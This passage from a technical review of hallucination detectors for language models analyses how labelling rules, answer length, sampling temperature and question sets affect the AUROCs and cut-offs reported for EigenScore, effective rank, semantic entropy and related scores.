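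Random mistakes by the judge can't easily explain this pattern. They would also pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they should do so for every detector, and semantic entropy's average on Llama rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760. The figures come from a single run without error bars, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The same experiments include a score called "eRank", whose AUROC on Mistral with NQ-Open fell from 0.925 to 0.678. It has the same name and entropy formula as Wang and colleagues' effective rank, but it uses eigenvalues instead of singular values. For singular values of 3 and 1, their formula gives 1.75, while the squared values, 9 and 1, give 1.38. The paper also treats a low eRank as a sign of hallucination, which is the opposite of Wang and colleagues' interpretation. It presents eRank as building on LogDet, a method that uses only one answer. The fall in eRank is therefore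 not a test of effective rank across sampled answers.

### Why ROUGE labels favour EigenScore

ROUGE accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, while the judge accepted 39.0%. Assume, for simplicity, that the judge accepted every answer that ROUGE did. The answers then form three groups:

| Group | Share | ROUGE label | Judge label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, close to the reference wording | 7.8% | Correct | Correct |
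| Correct, but long or worded differently | 31.2% | Wrong | Correct |
| Wrong | 61.0% | Wrong | Wrong |

With ROUGE labels, about a third of the pairs that AUROC compares consist of two correct answers, typically a long one and a short one. A detector gets credit for giving the long one the higher score. With the judge's labels, 80% of the pairs consist of a wrong answer and a correct one that ROUGE labels wrong.

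The two published AUROCs limit how well EigenScore can have done on this last kind of pair. Let $a$ be the share of pairs it orders properly when a wrong answer meets a correct one that ROUGE accepted, and $b$ the share when a wrong answer meets a correct one that ROUGE rejected. Let $c$ be the share of correct–correct pairs in which the answer that ROUGE rejected gets the higher score. Then

$$0.873 = 0.66a + 0.34c, \qquad 0.669 = 0.20a + 0.80b$$

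Since $c$ can't exceed 1, $a$ must be between 0.81 and 1, which puts $b$ between 0.59 and 0.63. So EigenScore separated wrong answers from the larger group of correct answers only a little better than chance, and much of its 0.873 came from easier comparisons.

EigenScore tends to be higher for long answers because it largely counts different wordings, and ten full sentences with the same meaning are less likely to match word for word than ten short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* reports correlations between EigenScore and answer length of 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. For semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, the correlations are 0.44 and 0.63. Some of this correlation could be legitimate, because a model may write longer and more varied answers to questions it can't answer reliably.

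If this explanation is right, shorter answers should shrink the gap between the two kinds of label. Adding five example questions with brief answers, such as "Paris" and "Cheetah", to the prompt reduced EigenScore's average fall from 7.7 points to 1.5 on Llama and from 16.1 to 6.6 on Mistral. Its AUROC with judge labels also rose, from 0.686 to 0.746 on Llama and from 0.656 to 0.694 on Mistral, so the answer format affected both the labels and detection.

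However, the examples also increased the number of NQ-Open questions that Llama declined to answer from 139 to 692, out of 3,610. The experiment counts refusals as hallucinations, so more than a quarter of Llama's "wrong" answers in that setting made no factual claim. A detector that does well there may be finding refusals as well as false answers, and the proportion of refusals can change with any new prompt or model.

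### Answer length as a detector

Length gives a simple baseline for EigenScore. The researchers tried the length of the judged answer, the mean length of the ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. With five examples in the prompt and judge labels, the average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the judged answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
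| Spread of ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| EigenScore | 0.746 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

On each model, at least one length statistic does slightly better than EigenScore without using hidden states. Wrong answers are longer on average even when the judge labels correctness, so length is partly a real signal. But the signal isn't stable across models, since the spread of lengths is the best of the three statistics on Llama and the worst on Mistral.

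Equal AUROCs for EigenScore and answer length don't prove that EigenScore measures only length, since two detectors can reach the same AUROC by catching different errors. Researchers would have to compare the EigenScores of wrong and correct answers of similar length to find out. Without that comparison, a good EigenScore result on verbose answers is weak evidence that the hidden states add anything to a word count.

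### The cut-off and the judge matter too

Chen and colleagues varied the ROUGE cut-off for labelling an answer correct, using LLaMA-7B on CoQA. As the cut-off rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.7, EigenScore's AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.808 and then 0.835. Its lead over lexical similarity, which measures word overlap between the sampled answers, grew from 0.6 to 4.2 points. They conclude that detection looks better under a more rigorous measure of correctness. But a higher cut-off also marks more correct answers wrong because of their length, so the gain could partly reflect the bias described above.

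The EigenScore results are more credible because the AUROC hardly changed when embedding similarity replaced ROUGE as the correctness label, and because the printed answers are mostly short phrases, which leave less room for a length penalty. The agreement between labels is only limited reassurance, since both can reject correct answers for containing extra information.

ROUGE doesn't always produce the higher figure. *Shaking to Reveal* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated EigenScore with ROUGE labels and with labels from DeepSeek-V3, which rated each answer's similarity to the reference from 0 to 1. Ratings above 0.5 counted as correct.

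| Question set | Llama-3 8B, ROUGE | Llama-3 8B, judge | Qwen2.5 7B, ROUGE | Qwen2.5 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.676 | 0.563 | 0.685 | 0.527 |
| TriviaQA | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 0.684 |
| CoQA | 0.706 | 0.743 | 0.757 | 0.723 |
| TydiQA | 0.683 | 0.726 | 0.630 | 0.610 |

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using the judge's labels instead of ROUGE labels lowers EigenScore's measured performance by 11 and 16 points on the two models, leaving it almost at chance on Qwen. On CoQA and TydiQA, the same change raises EigenScore's performance for Llama and lowers it for Qwen, so no fixed correction could convert ROUGE results into judge results.

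The judges also differ. GPT-4o mini was given the question and labelled each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. For CoQA and TydiQA, DeepSeek-V3 was given only the reference answers and the model's answer. Its top rating required exactly the same meaning, so a correct answer with extra details might lose marks. Luo and colleagues also ran the judge at temperature 1, so a borderline answer could get a different label on a second run.

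Semantic entropy's advantage in *The Illusion of Progress* also carried over only partly. Using judge labels, Luo and colleagues found that semantic entropy did better than EigenScore on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, but worse on CoQA and TydiQA, where the prompt includes a passage. All three question sets in *The Illusion of Progress* required answers from memory, so the two papers' results agree on that type of question.

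### Why figures from different papers don't line up

Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.812 for EigenScore on SQuAD with LLaMA-7B. *The Illusion of Progress* reports 0.720 with Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who put the two figures in one table might conclude that EigenScore works less well on newer Llama models, but the experiments differ in much more than the model:

| | Chen and colleagues | *The Illusion of Progress* |
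|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-7B, not instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned |
| Passage in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Number of questions | 5,928 | 4,150 |
| Temperature of sampled answers | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ROUGE cut-off | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| AUROC with ROUGE labels | 0.812 | 0.720 |

Without the passage, the model must recall the answer from memory instead of finding it in a text. Chen and colleagues' figures also include a step that truncates extreme hidden-state values. This step added about a point in their tests, so an implementation without it would score slightly lower. One or more of these differences could explain the 9-point gap. With judge labels, the second figure would be 0.638, and the apparent loss would nearly double.

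Comparisons within a paper are safer. Chen and colleagues used a fixed procedure and got 0.812, 0.839 and 0.808 on SQuAD with LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B. These results are evidence that ranking transfers between the three models, although the doubts about ROUGE still apply.

### Benchmarks with ready-made answers

The wording of a benchmark's answers can also reveal their labels. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six benchmarks, four of which supply ready-made true and false answers. A control detector that compared only the words of these answers, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the answer pairs. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 there but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. A high score on HaluEval is therefore poor evidence that a detector has found a hallucination signal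 in the hidden states.

Most of the 22 methods read a single answer, but some use several samples at test time, including EigenScore, SelfCheckGPT, a trained classifier called HaMI, and a probe on the variance of hidden states across ten samples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran EigenScore only on Llama-3.3-70B, where it scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on all six benchmarks. This looks like a clear failure to transfer to a larger model.

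However, the paper's reproducibility notes give a temperature of 0 for all generation. Ten answers at temperature 0 would be identical, leaving EigenScore no disagreement to measure. The variance probe would have had nothing to learn from either, yet it scored 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluBench. (The 0.78 also contradicts the paper's statement that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.) The settings may have differed between methods, or the notes may be wrong. Until that is clear, the EigenScore result can't count as evidence in either direction.

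Ready-made answers are a poor test of EigenScore because the score depends on the question and the model's own samples, not on the answer being judged. If a benchmark pairs a true and a false answer to the same question and the detector uses the same ten samples for both, both get the same score. The AUROC is then 0.5, even if EigenScore detects errors in the model's own answers well.

### What could be mistaken for transfer

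With ROUGE labels, the length of the judged answer alone has an AUROC between 0.760 and 0.934 on two models and three question sets, and it beats EigenScore in all six combinations. Results like these would usually count as evidence that a detector transfers well. With judge labels, the AUROC of length drops to between 0.616 and 0.691, and EigenScore beats it in five of the six combinations. Length seemed to transfer because the ROUGE rule tied the labels to this irrelevant property in every combination.

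The choice of correctness labels can reverse which model or dataset a detection method appears to work better on. With no example answers, EigenScore averages 0.817 on Mistral and 0.763 on Llama under ROUGE labels, but 0.656 on Mistral and 0.686 on Llama under judge labels. On Llama, its score falls by 6.4 points from NQ-Open to TriviaQA under ROUGE labels but rises by 4.8 points under judge labels.

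This doubt applies most to results that combine ROUGE labels with chat models writing full sentences. A cut-off chosen on such data also treats long correct answers as errors. With judge labels, EigenScore still ranked answers better than chance in all six combinations (0.638 to 0.734), so the labelling flaw doesn't account for all of its apparent transfer. The remaining signal is modest, and nobody has yet separated it from the real tendency of wrong answers to be longer.

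## What happens when the sampling temperature changes

Changing the sampling temperature changes only how often the model gives a particular answer, not the hidden states for that answer. Consistency scores measure the mix of sampled answers, so a new temperature can change nearly every score even though the model's knowledge is the same.

### A model with two possible answers

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, and its score for the preferred answer is higher by a gap $g$. By the sampling formula, it gives the preferred answer with probability $p$, and two samples differ with probability $2p(1-p)$:

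$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose a "known" question has a gap of 4 and an "unknown" one has a gap of 0.5. The detector samples ten answers to each, scores each question by the share of answer pairs that differ, and flags any score above 0.1. If the transport distance between the two answers is $D$, AvgWD equals $D$ times this score.

| Temperature | Chance two samples differ, known | Chance two samples differ, unknown | Chance the unknown question scores higher (ties count half) | Known question flagged | Unknown question missed |
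|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 72% | 0.3% |

The gap between the two questions' chances of disagreement grows from 0.01 at $T = 0.1$ to 0.43 at $T = 1$, then shrinks to 0.28 at $T = 2$. At a very low temperature, the model repeats its most likely answer to both questions, even when that answer is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. At a high temperature, its answers also vary on the question where one answer is much more likely than the rest.

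Raising the temperature from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ lowers the chance of ranking the two questions correctly only from 0.99 to 0.94, but it has a much larger effect on the cut-off. At $T = 1$, a cut-off of 0.1 lies between the expected scores of 0.04 and 0.47. At $T = 2$ it is below both expected scores, and the detector flags the known question 72% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 0.4 would reduce that to 11%, but the detector would then miss the unknown question 14% of the time. Most of the added error at $T = 2$ therefore comes from keeping the old cut-off. At $T = 0.1$ no cut-off would help much, because the two questions usually have exactly the same score.

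EigenScore and effective rank would order these two questions the same way AvgWD does, but most of their increase comes with the first odd answer. Suppose the two answers have perpendicular vectors of length 1. One odd answer among ten raises effective rank from 1 to 1.75, while an even split raises it only to 2. EigenScore, in base-10 logarithms, rises from −2.60 to −2.30 with one odd answer and only to −2.26 with an even split. AvgWD rises from 0 to $0.20D$ and then to $0.56D$. The first two scores therefore measure little more than whether the answers disagree at all, and a higher temperature makes some disagreement likely on almost every question.

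A real model chooses among far more than two answers, and this matters most at high temperatures. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the right token scores 15 points above every other, the model draws it 99% of the time at $T = 1$ but only 5% of the time at $T = 2$, because thousands of improbable tokens together now have most of the probability. Many systems prevent this by truncating the distribution. With top-k sampling, the model chooses only among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, and with $k = 5$ the right token in this example would keep a probability above 99% even at $T = 2$.

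Chen and colleagues set $k$ to 5 in their main experiments and excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up 1% of the probability (top-p sampling). A temperature of 1 can produce much less variety with these limits than without them, so a paper's recommended temperature is only meaningful together with its truncation rule.

### The judged answer has a temperature too

The detector's scores change with the temperature of the sampled answers. Changing the temperature of the judged answer changes which answers are wrong, possibly without changing any score.

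To see the size of this effect, take 100 known and 100 unknown questions of the kind above. The model's preferred answer is right for all the known questions and for half of the unknown ones. Assume that the detector works perfectly as a measure of uncertainty, giving every unknown question the same high score and every known question the same low score. Now vary only the temperature of the judged answer:

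| Temperature of the judged answer | Expected wrong answers, of 200 | AUROC | Wrong answers missed if all unknown questions are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 1 | 52 | 0.81 | 3% |
| 2 | 62 | 0.72 | 19% |

The extra errors at $T = 2$ occur on questions the model can answer correctly. The detector can't catch them because it scores the question, not the particular answer. AUROC falls by 0.11 even though the sampled answers, the scores and the cut-off are unchanged.

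An experiment that raises the temperature of the judged answer and the sampled answers together can't separate the two effects. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by keeping the judged answer's temperature at 0.1, and *The Illusion of Progress* did the same. Wang and colleagues, whose temperature experiment is described below, don't state the judged answer's temperature, so it's unclear whether that answer became more random as they raised the temperature. Their printed examples show that they generated it separately, because the judged answer to a question about basketball's all-star game, "2006", isn't among the sampled answers.

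A detector's operator can avoid the shift in scores when the product's temperature changes. Only the detector uses the sampled answers, so the operator can keep drawing them at the temperature used to choose the cut-off, even if users receive answers generated at another temperature. The temperature change can still affect which answers are wrong, but this effect should be small if the product answers at a low temperature.

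### What the temperature experiments found

Chen and colleagues found that temperature had a large effect on EigenScore and on lexical similarity, the word-overlap score, while the value of $k$ in top-k sampling had little effect. Both scores performed much worse above $T = 1$. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best temperature is between 0.1 and 1.

That range is too wide to use as a recommendation. Wang and colleagues tested four temperatures on Mistral-7B, with ten sampled answers and ROUGE labels. The figures below are average AUROCs over TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical set BioASQ. The last column shows P(False), which asks the model whether its own answer is false.

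| Temperature | Effective rank, middle layer | Effective rank, best of four layer choices | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | P(False) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.703 |
| 0.5 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.664 |

Effective rank and EigenScore hardly change between temperatures of 0.5 and 1, but lose 0.10 to 0.15 outside that range. This drop makes P(False) the best method in the table at both extremes, though it is the weakest at other temperatures. EigenScore is 0.12 lower at $T = 0.1$, the lowest temperature in Chen and colleagues' range, than at $T = 0.5$. Both scores still rank answers better than chance at every temperature, but less accurately outside the 0.5 to 1 range.

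The third column slightly overstates how well effective rank performs, because Wang and colleagues picked the best layer at each temperature after seeing the results. Using the middle layer throughout lowers the score by at most 0.004. They also say that the last layers work better at low temperatures and the middle layers at high ones, but their averages support only the claim about high temperatures. At $T = 2$, the two middle-layer options average 0.644 and 0.639, against 0.637 and 0.634 for the last-layer options. At $T = 0.1$, however, the single middle layer is also the best of the four. These results give no reason to change the layer when the temperature changes, at least for this model.

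On BioASQ, the AUROC of P(False) falls steadily from 0.772 at $T = 0.1$ to 0.687 at $T = 2$. If P(False) depended only on a fixed judged answer, the temperature used to sample the other answers shouldn't affect it. Either the judged answers changed with the temperature, or the prompt for P(False) also included some of the sampled answers. If the judged answers did change, part of the fall in the other columns does not come from the consistency scores.

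The drop in AUROC at $T = 2$ also depends on the dataset. Relative to $T = 1$, the AUROC of effective rank from the middle layer falls by 0.10 on TriviaQA, 0.13 on BioASQ, 0.15 on SQuAD and 0.16 on Natural Questions. On SQuAD, it falls to only 0.575.

Ding and colleagues tested a narrower range on Qwen3-8B, again with ten answers. Their averages cover CoQA, SQuAD, the mathematics problems of MATH-500, and summaries of news articles from CNN/DailyMail. AvgWD, EigenWD and effective rank use the middle layer:

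| Temperature | AvgWD | EigenWD | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy (group frequencies) | Lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.637 | 0.635 | 0.627 | 0.591 | 0.621 | 0.606 |
| 0.3 | 0.664 | 0.659 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.661 | 0.644 |
| 0.5 | 0.701 | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.686 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| 0.7 | 0.703 | 0.691 | 0.695 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.689 |
| 0.9 | 0.678 | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.670 | 0.680 | 0.678 |

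All six methods do best at 0.5 or 0.7. Ding and colleagues recommend roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. On Mistral, a temperature of 1 worked as well as 0.5, but on Qwen performance had already dropped slightly by 0.9. The models may not explain this difference, because the papers also differ in their questions, labels and possibly truncation rules. A temperature of about 0.5 is at or near the best in both tables, so it is the safest choice for an untested model.

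Neither table has error bars, but the fall at temperature 0.1 is too large and consistent to be chance, since every score based on disagreement drops in both tables. We can't draw any conclusion from a difference as small as the one between Qwen's 0.701 and 0.703.

### Why short answers suffer more at low temperatures

For Qwen, AvgWD varies more with temperature on CoQA and SQuAD than on MATH-500 and CNN/DailyMail, a difference that the averages hide. Across the five temperatures, it ranges from 0.642 to 0.749 on CoQA and from 0.577 to 0.678 on SQuAD, a spread of about 0.10 on both. The range is only 0.682 to 0.726 on MATH-500 and 0.647 to 0.680 on CNN/DailyMail. EigenWD and effective rank show the same pattern.

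The likely reason is answer length. Suppose that at some low temperature each token has a 1% chance of differing from the model's usual choice. A three-token answer is then unchanged 97% of the time, but a 300-token solution only 5% of the time. Answers to reading-comprehension questions are often a few words long, so at $T = 0.1$ most of them are identical across samples and the detector has no differences to measure. Worked solutions and summaries still vary between samples.

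This explanation needs a direct test, because Ding and colleagues also labelled the two pairs of tasks differently, using ROUGE for CoQA and SQuAD and GPT-4o as a judge for the other two. If length is the cause, a detector tuned on short answers at $T = 0.5$ should degrade less at a lower temperature when the same model writes full paragraphs.

### EigenScore's extra weakness at low temperatures

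In both experiments, a very low temperature hurts EigenScore more than it hurts effective rank. On Mistral, effective rank from the middle layer leads EigenScore by 0.031 at $T = 0.1$, compared with about 0.005 at $T = 0.5$ and $T = 1$. On Qwen, the lead is 0.036 at $T = 0.1$ and 0.002 at $T = 0.5$.

The formulas suggest why. When all ten answers are identical, effective rank is exactly 1 whatever the vectors are, so questions with no disagreement tie. EigenScore doesn't produce ties in this case. If $s$ is the squared length of the repeated answer's vector (after $J_d$ has removed the average of its entries), the score is

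$$E = \frac{1}{K}\left[\log(Ks+\alpha) + (K-1)\log\alpha\right]$$

This increases with $s$, so among questions with ten identical answers, EigenScore ranks those with longer vectors as more suspect, even though length doesn't indicate disagreement. Questions with ten identical answers are only part of the set at moderate temperatures, but they may be most of it at $T = 0.1$. In that case, their order strongly affects AUROC.

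AUROC gives ties half credit, so ordering tied questions arbitrarily would do no harm on average, but an order that tends to rank correct answers as more likely hallucinations than wrong ones lowers the score. On SQuAD with Qwen at $T = 0.1$, EigenScore's AUROC is 0.451, below chance, while effective rank scores 0.565 on the same samples. This would happen if correct answers there tended to have longer vectors than wrong ones. Ding and colleagues don't report vector lengths, so this is a conjecture, but anyone with the saved hidden states could check it quickly. If it's right, treating all questions with ten identical answers as ties would recover part of the AUROC that EigenScore loses. It would not help detect wrong answers that the model repeats every time, which become more common as the temperature falls.

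### Comparisons between methods also depend on temperature

Testing every method at only one temperature can make a method look better than it would at a different temperature. On Qwen, AvgWD beats lexical similarity by 0.021 at $T = 0.5$, the temperature Ding and colleagues used in their main experiments. At $T = 0.9$, both score 0.678, and EigenWD has overtaken AvgWD. On Mistral, EigenScore beats semantic entropy by 0.008 at $T = 0.5$, but trails it slightly at $T = 1$ and by 0.028 at $T = 0.1$.

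Most of these margins are small enough to be chance, but the leads claimed for new scores are often no bigger. Chen and colleagues ran their main comparison at a temperature of 0.5 and Wang and colleagues ran theirs at 1, each using the same temperature for every method. That is fair in one sense, but it doesn't give each method its own best temperature, and the main tables don't show whether doing so would change the winner.

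Text-based detectors face the same difficulty, sometimes in a more extreme form. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, studied methods that need only a model's text and token probabilities. One of them, called Stacked, is a trained classifier that combines token probabilities, answer lengths and the variety of meanings among the sampled responses. They tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and averaged the AUROC over three versions of the classifier:

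| Question set | T = 0.5 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (questions with several valid answers) | 0.700 | 0.461 |
| HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) | 0.634 | 0.706 |

Each set has about 200 questions. If half the answers were right, an AUROC of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so the rise on HotpotQA could well be chance. The fall on AmbigQA is much too large to be chance.

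On HotpotQA, Pawar and colleagues found that the share of questions whose responses all had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, which gave the classifier more disagreement to use. On AmbigQA, however, detection was best at the temperature where the responses agreed most often, possibly because a question can have several valid answers. For example, one question asks how many members a criminal jury has, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction. Raising the temperature may bring out more of these answers, and a detector that treats variety as a sign of error will flag them.

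Stacked is a supervised mixture of several signals, so its results don't apply directly to EigenScore or AvgWD. But the hidden states of "6" and "12" also differ, and a hidden-state score doesn't show whether both answers are valid or one is wrong, so there is no reason to expect it to avoid the same problem. Most questions used by Wang and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues have one accepted answer, which may be why a similar middle range of temperatures works best throughout their results.

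### Keeping the old cut-off

All of the hidden-state results above are AUROCs, so they are evidence only about whether the ranking of answers transfers. None of the temperature experiments in these three papers tests a cut-off chosen at one temperature by counting its missed errors and false alarms at another.

A cut-off chosen at one sampling temperature is likely to work poorly at another. In the two-answer example, moving from $T = 0.5$ to $T = 1$ barely changed the ranking but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 17%. Chen and colleagues' printed cases allow a similar calculation for a real EigenScore. The question that drew only "substitute" and "a substitute" at $T = 0.5$ scored −2.40, well below their cut-off of −1.74. The second wording raised one eigenvalue from the floor value of 0.001 to 0.176, which added 0.22 to the score. Three more wordings with eigenvalues of that size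 would bring the score to −1.74, and the detector would be about to flag a correct answer even though its meaning had stayed the same.

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 may or may not add three wordings to a typical correct answer, depending on the model, the truncation rule and the length of the answers. Short factual answers may not change. In one of the cases printed by Wang and colleagues, Llama-2 7B still answered "yuri gagarin" in every draw at $T = 1$ when asked for the first man in space. Answers that can take many forms are more likely to vary.

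An operator who changes the sampling temperature could reset the cut-off without new correctness labels by choosing the value that flags the same share of questions as before. This would correct for a general rise or fall in the scores, but not for any decline in how well they rank answers by likelihood of error. It also assumes that the questions and the judged answers stay the same, so that the number of errors to catch is unchanged. At very low temperatures, matching the earlier share may be impossible because many questions can have the same score, and any cut-off flags all of them or none.

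Checking the actual error rates still requires labelled answers. Pawar and colleagues similarly conclude that text-based methods, including those that need no labels for training, need their thresholds calibrated on representative data. They recommend choosing the temperature, the number of responses and the threshold together for each use.

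## What happens when the questions change

A new set of questions can change how long the answers are, how many ways they can be worded, whether the prompt includes a source text, and how many answers are wrong, whereas a new sampling temperature changes only how often the model gives each answer. Any of these changes in the questions can make a consistency score less reliable or its cut-off unsuitable, even if the model still varies its answers mainly when it is unsure.

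### What differs between sets of questions

A small change to the instructions can make answers much longer. Kossen and colleagues told models to answer "as briefly as possible" in one setting and to write a "single brief but complete sentence" in another. The second instruction made the answers about six times as long. Longer answers are less likely to match word for word, which raises EigenScore. The ten invented paraphrases described earlier score −1.66, above Chen and colleagues' cut-off of −1.74, so the detector could start flagging correct answers just because they are written as sentences.

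Ten summaries of an article will usually all differ, so none of the eigenvalues comes from an exact repeat. EigenScore then no longer reflects the number of distinct wordings, as it does for short answers, and depends only on how far apart the vectors are.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, tested whether an answer's phrasing is related to its correctness. They used GPT-3.5 to group a model's answers by sentence template and found nearly the same accuracy in each group. Phrasing is therefore a weak indicator of correctness, although it affects EigenScore.

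Their main aim was to speed up repeated sampling, partly by making the less informative words more predictable. This should also remove some of the irrelevant variety in phrasing. EigenScore's AUROC rose in five of eight combinations of model and question set and fell in three, for an average gain of only 0.003. Variety in phrasing may do little harm to the ranking within one set, where most answers have a similar form. The scores could still shift between a set with short answers and one with full sentences.

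A source text changes what counts as an error. If the prompt contains an article to summarise, a hallucination usually means a claim the article doesn't support. A model might add the same true fact from memory to all ten sampled summaries. The samples would agree on that fact, but a strict judge would mark them wrong. The same statement would be correct in a question-answering test without the article.

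The share of wrong answers also varies widely between datasets. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B. The reference answer was not among the six for 31% of the questions in TriviaQA and 64% of those in Natural Questions. If these were the shares of wrong answers, a detector with the same rates of missed errors and false alarms on both datasets would have a larger share of correct flags on Natural Questions.

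### Questions with several correct answers

Suppose a model is asked ten times to name a noble gas and answers helium four times, neon three times, argon twice and krypton once. All ten answers are correct. When asked ten times for the year of an obscure treaty, the model gives two different years five times each, so at least half of its answers are wrong. The table assumes that different answers have perpendicular vectors of length 1. EigenScore uses base-10 logarithms, and semantic entropy uses natural logarithms.

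| Question | Semantic entropy | Effective rank | EigenScore | AvgWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noble gas, all answers correct | 1.28 | 3.88 | −1.66 | 1.10 |
| Treaty year, at least half wrong | 0.69 | 2.00 | −2.26 | 0.79 |

All four scores rate the noble-gas question as more suspect. With a cut-off of −1.74, EigenScore would flag the correct answers and pass the guess about the treaty. As with the AmbigQA question about jury sizes, the scores don't distinguish several valid answers from a guess.

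The problem is worst in sets that mix open questions with questions that have one answer, such as the requests a chatbot receives. If every question were equally open, all the scores would be higher, but wrong answers might still vary more than correct ones. Summarisation is close to this case, because almost any article has many acceptable summaries.

### How well the ranking holds up

Wang and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison between question sets, since they kept the temperature, number of samples, layer and labelling rule fixed. The AUROCs in the table are averaged over their three models. The last column is for length-normalised entropy, a score based on the token probabilities of the sampled answers.

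| Question set | EigenScore | Effective rank | Semantic entropy | P(False) | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.839 | 0.841 | 0.831 | 0.749 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA | 0.757 | 0.764 | 0.756 | 0.708 | 0.680 |
| Natural Questions | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.671 |
| SQuAD | 0.719 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.662 | 0.654 |

EigenScore's reported performance varies by 0.12 between question sets, but its average over the four sets varies by only about 0.02 between models, from 0.752 to 0.771. The choice of questions therefore affects reported performance far more than which of these three models is used, or whether the method is EigenScore, effective rank or semantic entropy.

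EigenScore does best on the specialised biomedical questions with all three models. That doesn't prove that medical errors are easier to detect, because the labels come from ROUGE, and a detector can score well against those labels by picking out long answers. The last column also shows that a score that works on other questions can fail on medical ones. Length-normalised entropy has its lowest average on BioASQ, and with Llama-2 7B it falls to 0.470, slightly below chance. The scores that compare the answers' meanings or vectors didn't fail in this way.

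Wang and colleagues describe effective rank as unstable on SQuAD and suggest that hidden states may track uncertainty less consistently when a task requires reading and reasoning. Their results don't support this well, because effective rank varies less between models on SQuAD than on any other dataset (from 0.721 to 0.726), and semantic entropy, which doesn't use hidden states, also has its lowest average there. The difficulty more likely comes from the questions, the labels or the way the models fail on this dataset.

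Ding and colleagues tested tasks that differ more from trivia. These are their AUROCs averaged over five models, three from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family:

| Task | AvgWD | EigenWD | Effective rank | EigenScore | Range of EigenScore over the five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.712–0.799 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 0.744 | 0.739 | 0.718 | 0.712 | 0.627–0.785 |
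| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.693 | 0.695 | 0.654–0.718 |
| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.620–0.685 |

All four scores rank answers better than chance on every task with every model, so the signal isn't limited to short factual answers. It is weaker on mathematics and weakest on summaries. Part of the drop may come from the labels, which came from GPT-4o for these two tasks and from ROUGE for the other two. A text can also have many acceptable summaries, which would weaken the signal too.

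AvgWD's lead over EigenScore is 0.033 on CoQA and 0.032 on SQuAD, but 0.023 on MATH-500 and 0.014 on CNN/DailyMail. Ding and colleagues argue that a single vector obscures errors in long answers, but if so, the lead should be largest on solutions and summaries. The extra vectors seem to help, though not mainly for that reason.

The averages also don't show how much the effect of the questions depends on the model. SQuAD is the task, out of four, where EigenScore performs best with Llama-3.1-8B (0.785) and worst with Qwen3-8B (0.627), so testing each model alone would lead to opposite conclusions about reading-comprehension questions.

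Gao and colleagues found similar reversals with 400 questions from each set, a temperature of 0.8 and GPT-4o labels:

| Question set | EigenScore, Llama-2 7B chat | EigenScore, Mistral-7B instruct | Semantic entropy, Llama-2 | Semantic entropy, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.706 | 0.751 | 0.864 | 0.846 |
| NQ-Open | 0.658 | 0.665 | 0.818 | 0.799 |
| SQuAD | 0.700 | 0.652 | 0.825 | 0.767 |
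| HaluEval | 0.663 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.843 |

The models wrote their own answers to the HaluEval questions, so the giveaway wording of that benchmark's ready-made answers isn't a concern. With 400 questions, half of them answered wrongly, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.026. The differences between datasets for EigenScore on Llama could be due to chance, but the gap between SQuAD and HaluEval on Mistral is too large to be chance.

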